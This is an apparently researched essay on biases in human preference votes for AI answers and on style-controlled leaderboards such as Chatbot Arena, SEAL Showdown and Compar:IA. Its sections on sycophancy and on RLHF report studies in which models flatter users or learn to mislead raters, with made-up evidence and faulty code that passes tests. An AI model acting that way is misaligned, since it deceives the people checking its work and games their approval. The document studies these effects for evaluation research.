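Every rating in the table would be the same if the reviewers' ideologies were −1.5, −1 and 1, A's quality were −0.2 and B's were 1.6, but B would then be the better note. In general, the ratings don't change if we subtract any number from every reviewer's ideology and add that number times each note's leaning to the note's quality. Gamba and colleagues prove that, for any two notes with different leanings, some such shift reverses their order. Therefore, no method that uses ratings alone can guarantee the right order, even if the ratings are perfectly precise.

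The argument also applies to paired choices. If a reviewer chooses between A and B based on the difference between the two ratings, that difference equals the gap in quality plus the reviewer's ideology times the gap in leaning. This model is BARP with a graded leaning instead of group membership.

The method returns a single answer because it penalizes large estimates. Gamba and colleagues prove that, if the quality of notes is unrelated to their leaning and both average zero, the method places the neutral point between true neutrality and the average reviewer's ideology. In the example, the average reviewer stands at 0.5. If the method put the neutral point halfway, at 0.25, it would estimate A's quality at 0.55 and B's at 0.85. B overtakes A once the neutral point passes 0.1. The neutral point's exact position depends on how heavily the method penalizes large quality estimates compared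 with large ideology estimates. An engineer might set these penalties for technical reasons without realizing that they affect whose view counts as neutral.

Under the theorem's conditions, the method ranks every set of notes correctly only if the average reviewer is neutral. Recruiting more reviewers from the same one-sided pool doesn't help. Gamba and colleagues tested this on simulated ratings, not real Community Notes data, and left out the further filters that X applies. They think a skewed pool is likely because reviewers volunteer.

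### Items of known quality

An analyst needs information from outside the votes to separate bias from quality. One source is gold pairs, whose correct order is already known, like those used with CrowdBT. The two items in a pair must differ in the suspected feature, because a preference for length can't be detected from comparisons of equally long answers.

Items known to be equally good are especially useful. If one photograph shows a man and another shows a woman of exactly the same age, any consistent tendency among raters to choose one over the other is bias. If the man won 60% of these comparisons, the average bias would be roughly 0.4. A single pair could be misleading, since the man may look old for his age, so it is better to average over many pairs.

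Knowing only which item is better provides less information. If an expert confirms that A is better than B in the example with long answers, the bonus for length must exceed 0.2, but it could be 0.3 or 3.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues use such labels to decide whether to apply a correction at all. Their procedure collects trusted verdicts on a few pairs, from a stronger judge or from people, and applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these verdicts at least as often as the uncorrected ones. They ran it 6,000 times for each number of labeled pairs. With five pairs it wrongly applied the correction twice, and with ten or more it never did so. (Because the runs reused 60 sets of items, the true error rate per set could still be as high as 6%.)

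The procedure is much worse at identifying when a correction would help. In sets where length was unrelated to quality, it applied the correction in 22% of runs with five labeled pairs and 59% with 40. With 40 pairs, it found 76% of the top items, compared with 85% when the correction was always applied. It is therefore more useful as a safeguard against harmful corrections than as a way to measure bias.

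The labels must also be free of the bias in question. Gamba and colleagues point out that expert-labeled examples make the experts' own perspective the neutral point. If experts like long answers as much as the crowd does, their labels will confirm the crowd's ranking.

### The same content in two forms

The analyst can also show raters a short and a long version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, quality cancels and the log-odds of choosing the long one equal the length bonus c, apart from any position effect. In the example with models A and B, raters would choose the long version about 65% of the time, which implies a bonus of 0.6. Subtracting this from B's score turns B's apparent lead of 0.2 into a true lead of 0.4 for A. With 400 independent votes, the 95% interval for the bonus would run from about 0.4 to 0.8, which excludes 0.2, the value at which A and B would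 be equal.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this design with four AI judges. They analyzed the votes twice, first with a separate score for each version and then with one score for both. In each analysis they set c to various values up to 1 above or below the estimate, refitted the scores, and recorded how much the log-likelihood changed. With separate scores, the log-likelihood did not change in any of 48 sets of comparisons, although the largest sets were 26 times the size of the smallest. With shared scores, it changed by 10.8 for sets with eight pieces of content and by 172.7 for sets with 40. A change of 10.8 means the best value of c makes the votes about 50,000 times as probable as the worst value.

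Both analyses used the same votes, so c became identifiable only through the assumption that both versions have the same quality. That assumption was reasonable for clauses with no content, but it would be doubtful if the longer version explained a difficult step or gave a useful example. Researchers who hold content fixed in experiments with human raters must also decide what counts as the same content.

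### Raters known to be neutral

A third option is to find a rater known to have no bias. In BARP, the votes already determine the differences between raters' biases, so setting one rater's θ to zero determines all the others. In the example with the three recruiters, the men really are better qualified by 0.7 if the second recruiter is neutral, but the two groups are equally qualified if the recruiters' biases average 0.7.

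The votes alone cannot reveal which rater is neutral. If the whole crowd leans one way, a rater in the middle is no more likely to be neutral than anyone else. Identifying a neutral rater requires other evidence, such as the rater's record on items of known quality. A single neutral rater is also an imprecise reference point, because any error in estimating that rater's bias shifts the whole group's scores by the same amount. A panel of neutral raters would reduce this error.

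Knowing that the raters' biases cancel on average is also enough, even if no single rater is neutral. Recruiting equal numbers of people from the left and the right makes the biases cancel only if both sides lean equally strongly. Gamba and colleagues discuss the less demanding approach of accepting only notes that reviewers on both sides rate highly. In their model, such notes have high quality and little leaning, so their estimated quality hardly depends on where the neutral point is. This approach can identify some good notes without settling which reviewers are neutral, but it will reject a good note that leans strongly to one side.

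## Experiments on what human raters reward, 2023 to 2026

Votes alone can't show whether answers with more headers win because raters like headers or because those answers are better. A regression can control for other features, but the result depends on which features the analyst has measured. On the French arena Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in headers was associated with 22% higher odds of winning, but only 9% after they controlled for other formatting.

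An experimenter can instead create the difference by randomly choosing which version of an answer each rater sees. Both versions then go to similar raters with similar questions, so a systematic difference in the choices must come from what the experimenter changed. If the change leaves the content alone, the difference in choices can't come from a difference in quality. If a change of style also alters the content, the experimenter can check separately which answers are correct and whether the raters' judgments match.

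Most of the experiments below date from 2023 and 2024. Their raters were probably similar to today's, but they judged answers from AI models far weaker than those of 2026.

### Short answers and wrong answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three had factual errors of varying number and severity, and two had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

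On the paid platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings:

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
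| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while three major errors lowered it by 66. A long answer with major errors would therefore get about 58% of the votes against a short correct one, counting a tie as half a vote. The experts preferred the short correct answer, which would get about 69% of their votes. But they rated it only five points above a long answer with several minor errors. The expert ratings are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

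Wu and Aji also conclude that judges prefer answers with factual errors to answers with bad grammar. For major factual errors, this conclusion rests on a ten-point Elo gap among crowd workers, which gives the factually wrong answers a 51% chance of winning. The experts clearly preferred the answers with bad grammar.

The penalty for short answers is only partly bias, because 50 words hold less information than 100 and a reader may reasonably want more. Wu and Aji found better evidence against the crowd workers in a second round, when they asked about accuracy separately. Short answers with major errors got an accuracy rating of 955, and short correct answers got 963. The workers apparently hadn't noticed the errors, so telling them that accuracy matters more than detail would not have helped.

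In recent work, longer answers are again associated with higher ratings, though this does not show that length raises ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model and the answer's position. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.6 more rating points, compared with 1.9 for lists and headings. Length had the strongest association of all the features, although the survey had not asked participants whether they cared about it.

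### Confident answers

Readers who can't easily check a claim may judge it by how sure the writer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by giving five AI models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers was written without any such instruction. The 1,500 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

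Native English speakers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, marked which answers contained errors. Their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues labeled a sample of 300 answers themselves as an estimate of the truth, excluding those in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
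|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported errors in cautious answers slightly more than half as often as the researchers did, but only about a tenth as often in authoritative answers. Complex language did not clearly change how many factual errors raters reported.

The figures in the researchers' column are uncertain because the sample had only about 60 answers per instruction. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% is a difference between roughly 6 and 14 answers, and may be partly chance. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instruction changed the content as well as the tone. Still, raters reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers, and nothing suggests that those answers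 actually had fewer.

A separate group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than answers written without an instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. Across all answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more confident. These raters saw two answers at a time but scored each separately, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much sounding confident helps an answer in a pairwise vote.

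### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and had an AI model write two replies to a user who held each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other argued for the misconception and was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, compared each pair, which gave 1,330 choices.

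The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Sharma and colleagues measured this difficulty by the probability that the AI model Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. They doubt that more votes from non-experts would be enough to remove sycophancy.

The workers in this test were not the people who held the mistaken beliefs, so the test measures whether a persuasive false argument can win over a bystander, not whether people enjoy hearing that they are right. Sharma and colleagues expected bystanders to be more reliable than the people who held the beliefs, whereas on an arena the person who wrote the question also votes. Some of the "wrong" choices may also be defensible, because the hardest group of misconceptions includes debatable claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that processed food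 has made human diets worse.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in existing data. They had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

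*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on three datasets, including Chatbot Arena's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A plain count of agreeable winners would therefore overstate the bias, because it would include answers that were right to agree. The paper also describes 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues showing that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their dealings with others. The early finding has therefore held up, but in a weaker and more conditional form.

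### What happens when a model trains on approval

If a developer trains a model on people's choices, the model may learn to exploit whatever those people overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after such training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training with a reward model.)

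In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions with known answers, and raters earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model specific to the task and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they simulated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

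| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change.

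Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. The freelancers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model's training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's made-up evidence was more believable and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

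In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. The code they inspected cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Training could therefore improve little except the model's persuasiveness, because the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it.

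They then repeated the training for the version based on Arena votes, but supplied the full passages and had a newer model reason before answering. The model's share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result thus seems to depend on the particular model or prompt as well as on the missing text. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since real raters can't check everything either.

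This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but a weaker one to the findings about raters. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, and people approved far more of the trained model's wrong answers, regardless of why it wrote as it did. Raters can therefore approve of two equally accurate models at quite different rates. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on actual correctness, and its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

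Other evidence on training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased as they selected more strongly for answers that the reward model scored highly. Hosking and colleagues found that answers from Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models' answers of the same perceived quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

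### The same text, delivered differently

A 2026 experiment on Compar:IA kept the wording of answers the same and varied their delivery, unlike the experiments above, where the competing answers differed in wording. The site normally streams answers, so visitors watch the text appear as the model writes it. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between streaming a new answer and showing a stored one all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this random choice in *Worth the Wait?* to measure how delivery affects the vote.

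Among answers to the same prompt, showing an answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4), excluding ties. The 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. That difference corresponds to roughly 1.2 on the score scale, or 200 Elo points. Voters also called the instant version superficial, incomplete or incorrect more often, although the text was identical.

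The draw makes the first comparison a true experiment, but the new answer may differ from the stored one. The second comparison uses exactly the same text, but the streamed version was always shown first, so the date and perhaps the opposing model also differed. The effect is in the same direction in both comparisons and is too large for a small flaw in either to explain.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) had suggested the opposite, that people might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer two explanations for the result, though the votes can't show which is right. Visitors may give credit for work they can watch, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually.

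Chen, Zhu and Zheng used 324,029 conversations to test whether raters favor answers that stream more slowly than usual for their length because the model's provider is busy. Doubling the wait raised an answer's chance of winning by at most about 1.4 percentage points, and may not have raised it at all.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat different result from a laboratory experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answer to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful, and those who waited 9 seconds found them most useful. The delay explained only about 4% of the variation in the thoughtfulness ratings. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because these participants rated one chatbot during an assigned task, while the arena's visitors chose between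 two answers to their own questions. The laboratory delay also came before the first word.

People may also mark down work because they know an AI made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite 2025 research by Rix and colleagues in which beliefs about effort helped explain why consumers value AI-made products less. This bias would matter in a comparison between human and AI writing, but it should mostly cancel out on an arena, where voters know that both answers come from AI.

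The effect of delivery does not cancel out if the site replays some models' answers more often than others'. The site could correct for this by adding a term to the ranking model, much like the one for position, because the same model's answers appear both with and without replay. It would need to record which answers it replayed.

### Other raters and other tasks

Even a well-run experiment's results may not hold for other raters, tasks or sizes of change. In Wu and Aji's data, major errors lowered an answer's score by 66 points with crowd workers and 270 with experts, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered it by a similar amount with both groups, 121 and 133 points. Recruiting better-educated raters might therefore reduce the under-penalizing of major errors but leave the length penalty almost unchanged. The length penalty was also measured only for a cut from 100 words to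 50, so it is little guide to the difference between 800 words and 900.

Expert raters can do fairly well on difficult material. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers compared AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The work all came from Claude Opus 4.6, which was prompted differently to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers' 1,530 choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time, and the rankings built from those choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with that order. When lawyers instead scored the work against a checklist, the correlation was 0.15.

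The result is encouraging for pairwise comparison, but it doesn't show what the lawyers were responding to. A prompt written to improve legal work may also make it longer or tidier. Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree because they all rely on surface features only loosely related to quality.

The Compar:IA result may not transfer easily either. According to Termignon and colleagues, the site's users are unpaid volunteers without accounts, about 89% of the prompts are in French, and schools and universities use it widely. The site could replay an answer only if someone had already entered the same prompt, which probably happens more often with classroom exercises than with personal questions. A student doing an exercise may also read less carefully than someone who needs the answer. To subtract a measured bias from a ranking, an analyst would do better to run the experiment on that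 ranking's own raters, with the kinds of questions they normally ask.

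## Adjusting AI leaderboards for length and formatting, 2024 to 2026

Public AI leaderboards subtract an estimate of what length and formatting add to a model's votes. They base this estimate on ordinary votes, not on experiments with their own raters. The usual method is style control, which Chatbot Arena introduced in August 2024. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with variables for the differences in length and formatting between two answers, so that the scores estimate how the AI models would compare if their answers had the same style.

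### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced the method in a post titled *Does style matter?* It wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. One possible reason was that some models wrote longer answers with more formatting.

LMSYS measured four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each feature it calculated a proportional difference:

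difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

If A's answer has 520 tokens and B's has 500, the difference is 0.02. If A's has 40 and B's has 20, it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then put the four differences on a common scale and added them to the model. With d as A's score minus B's,

ln [P / (1 − P)] = d + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here P is the chance that A wins, the z's are the scaled differences, and each γ is a coefficient that applies to every model and every voter. The γ terms adjust for style in the same way that the 1977 order effect adjusts for position. The program estimates the scores and the γ's together.

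LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the votes between equally strong models. This advantage equals about 43 Elo points, compared with only 3 to 5 for each formatting feature. When the statistical model omits length, the formatting coefficients are roughly two to four times as large. They then include part of the effect of length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists, headers and bold text.

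The adjustment changed the ranking noticeably:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking, and when scores are that close, a small change in score can move a model many places. Claude 3 Opus could also be 14th, 8th or 10th, depending on the choice of features. In the hard-prompts category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

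LMSYS presented the method as a first step and acknowledged that it relies on observational data. Explaining the reasoning step by step, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS hoped to address this problem with randomized trials of length and formatting.

### Later changes at Arena

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, tried adding emoji and tone to the features it adjusted for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used an AI model to label the tone of the answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length remained by far the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238. Emoji had practically no effect (−0.004). A very positive tone helped slightly (0.029), while neutral (−0.026) and negative (−0.043) tones hurt. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

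It is hard to say how much of this is bias. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to "roast" them. Adjusting for tone in those conversations would take credit away from chatbots for doing what the user asked. A negative tone may also accompany a bad answer. In Arena's example of a negative answer, the chatbot criticizes the wording of a riddle about a girl's siblings and then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one.

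The style coefficients seem to change slowly. LMArena (2025) examined votes from April to July 2025 and found them fairly stable over that period.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its web search leaderboard, because style had different effects there. This suggests that style-controlled scores are the default for ordinary chat. Arena also publishes the full history of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, and LMArena has released the code that calculates them.

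In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more biases to the ranking model for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. It had begun turning 10% of the sessions in which a visitor chats with a single model into contests between two randomly chosen models. In these contests, voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

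The position term corrects a clear bias, because the side of the screen on which an answer appears doesn't affect its quality. The advantage a model gets when the preceding answer came from the same organization may be partly real. In the 2025 data, LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did better in later rounds of a conversation if the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model, perhaps because a model continues more smoothly from text like its own. Removing this advantage still makes sense for a general ranking, since the advantage depends on which model happened to answer before.

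### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

The data company Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people use an ordinary chat application that occasionally shows them a second answer, from a different model, to compare with the answer from the model they were already talking to. Both answers appear gradually, side by side and without the models' names.

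Scale AI's ranking model includes terms for which side of the screen an answer appears on and whether it came from the model already in use. It also includes three style features, which are the differences in length, number of formatting elements and loading time. People preferred answers that were longer, more formatted and slower to load. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they also reflect any tendency of better models to write more.

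| Model | Raw rank | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the adjustment for length. OpenAI's o3 gained from the adjustment for formatting because its answers often reached Scale AI's application unformatted. This is perhaps the best case for an adjustment, since the lack of formatting came from how the model was connected and is weak evidence of its ability. The adjustments for length and loading time then canceled o3's gain.

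The case for adjusting for loading time is weaker. Scale AI suspects that users take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking. But "Thinking" versions of Claude are slow because they reason before answering, and Scale AI found that they beat the ordinary versions on harder questions. The adjustment may therefore remove credit for better answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's analysis supports this concern, because longer waits hardly affected votes when the delays came from busy providers and had little to do with the content.

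### A study of 137,293 French votes

The most detailed study of style control, published by Zilinskas and colleagues in September 2026, uses votes from the French arena Compar:IA. It analyzes 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, covering 116 models with at least 100 votes each. The arena's leaderboard has been public since November 2025, as Termignon and colleagues report, and applies style control by default.

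They reconstructed each answer as it looked when the visitor voted, because 11% of conversations continued after the vote and the later text could not have influenced it. They then measured 13 features of the answers: five kinds of formatting, length, three readability scores, two measures of vocabulary and two of sentence length.

Like Arena, they gave every model its own score and added the differences in features between the two answers as predictors. But they standardized the plain difference instead of the proportional one, so their coefficients are not comparable with Arena's. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning increase when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

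| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

For bold text, 11% higher odds would turn an even contest into about 53 against 47, a difference of 18 Elo points. The 27% in the first column would correspond to 42 points. Heavily formatted answers usually have headers and lists as well as bold text, and tend to be long, so each feature's estimated effect shrinks as the others are added to the model. The full model uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. This restriction doesn't explain the drop, because the figure for bold text with the other formatting was 20.4% on those same votes.

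Vocabulary variety has the strongest positive association in the full model. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by calculating the share of distinct words in every run of 50 consecutive words in an answer and averaging the results. This measure hardly depends on the answer's length. When they left out common function words, left out capitalized words (to exclude names), or used a different measure of variety, the increase in odds was between 11.7% and 13.3%.

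Voters probably don't notice vocabulary variety itself. It falls when an answer repeats itself and rises when an answer uses specific technical terms, so the measure may partly reflect content. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore avoid calling it "richness".

The 8.3% figure for length is hard to interpret because the full model also includes the number of different words in the whole answer divided by its total word count. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, because common words recur. It has a strong negative coefficient (−26.3%), so it accounts for part of the association with length.

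Style also explains little about individual votes. The statistical model with formatting predicted the winner of 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and the full statistical model 64.2%. A style feature can still matter for the ranking if it appears in nearly all of an AI model's answers, because the small advantage then recurs across many votes.

### One coefficient for every conversation

Style control assumes that a feature has the same effect everywhere, but on Compar:IA the associations vary a lot. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the answers at the median length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and only 6.3% among the longer ones. A single coefficient would correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones. Arena's use of proportional length differences should reduce this problem, because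 100 extra tokens count for less when both answers are long.

Bold text was less strongly associated with winning votes in longer conversations. In the statistical model with formatting alone, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the visitor voted after one question and 7.4% higher odds after several. In the full model, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary variety fell from 16.2% to 13.7%, but that change was not statistically significant.

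One explanation is that bold text and headers help readers find their way in an answer, and that visitors rely on them most when they have little else to judge by. After several questions, visitors have also seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. Zilinskas and colleagues take the idea from research on teaching materials, where a review of 103 studies found that such cues improve learning on average. That research doesn't directly support extending the idea to longer conversations. The nearest comparison available is between learners with more and less prior knowledge, and it found no difference between them.

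Visitors also choose whether to continue. Those who ask several questions may be more demanding, or may have had two good answers that were hard to tell apart. An experiment could test the explanation by adding or removing formatting at random. If the explanation is right, formatting should have a larger effect after one question than after several.

The effect of formatting also depends on the task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks, which would explain why they seem to have almost no effect overall. Bold text helped in most tasks but not clearly in translation, where there is little reason to use it. These figures are rough because the requests were sorted by keyword, and about a third fit no category. But they suggest that voters reward some formatting because it suits the task, which would make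 it part of a good answer.

### Which models move

Adjusting for formatting alone left the Compar:IA ranking broadly intact. The correlation between the raw and adjusted scores was 0.985, and the two rankings ordered the competing models differently in only 5.3% of the contests that visitors voted on. However, several well-known models moved many places. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

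The full model changed the rankings more. The correlation between adjusted and raw scores fell to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 AI models moved by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, dropped 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 gained 43.

Style control had an even larger effect on the public leaderboard, which uses different data and filters. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable based on other evaluations, but that can't validate the method. Some oddities also remained. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 4th with or without style control, ahead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 15th to 27th after the adjustment.

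### Checking the rankings against benchmarks

If style control removes a bias without removing real differences in quality, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks, the broadest of which is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organization Epoch AI. The table gives the rank correlation between each Compar:IA ranking and each benchmark.

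| Benchmark | Models in both | Raw | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
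| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The ranking with formatting control agreed slightly less well with all seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did, but none of the differences was decisive. For the Epoch index, the change in agreement was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to 0.054. The difference for FrontierMath was the closest to being decisive, with an interval that ended exactly at zero. The seven results are not independent, because the benchmarks share many models and all the comparisons use the same votes, so their shared direction is less notable than it would otherwise be.

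Full control agreed less well than the raw ranking on six of the seven. The exception, Aider Polyglot, had only ten models. The drop from 0.717 to 0.635 on the Epoch index is also uncertain, since the interval for the change runs from −0.199 to 0.005. Full control removes the credit for vocabulary variety, which may partly reflect content, so a real drop would not be surprising.

GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium moved furthest in the examples from the public leaderboard, but the benchmarks can't test those changes because neither model is among the 38 matched with the Epoch index.

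Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with Arena's, which also come from human votes. Formatting control slightly improved the agreement in all four comparisons. The largest improvement was with Arena's style-controlled ranking for French, where the correlation rose from 0.701 to 0.773. These differences were not decisive either, and better agreement between two rankings after the same kind of adjustment is weak evidence of which one is closer to quality.

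I would therefore expect neither side of the argument about style control to be persuaded by these results.

### Bias, or credit for better answers

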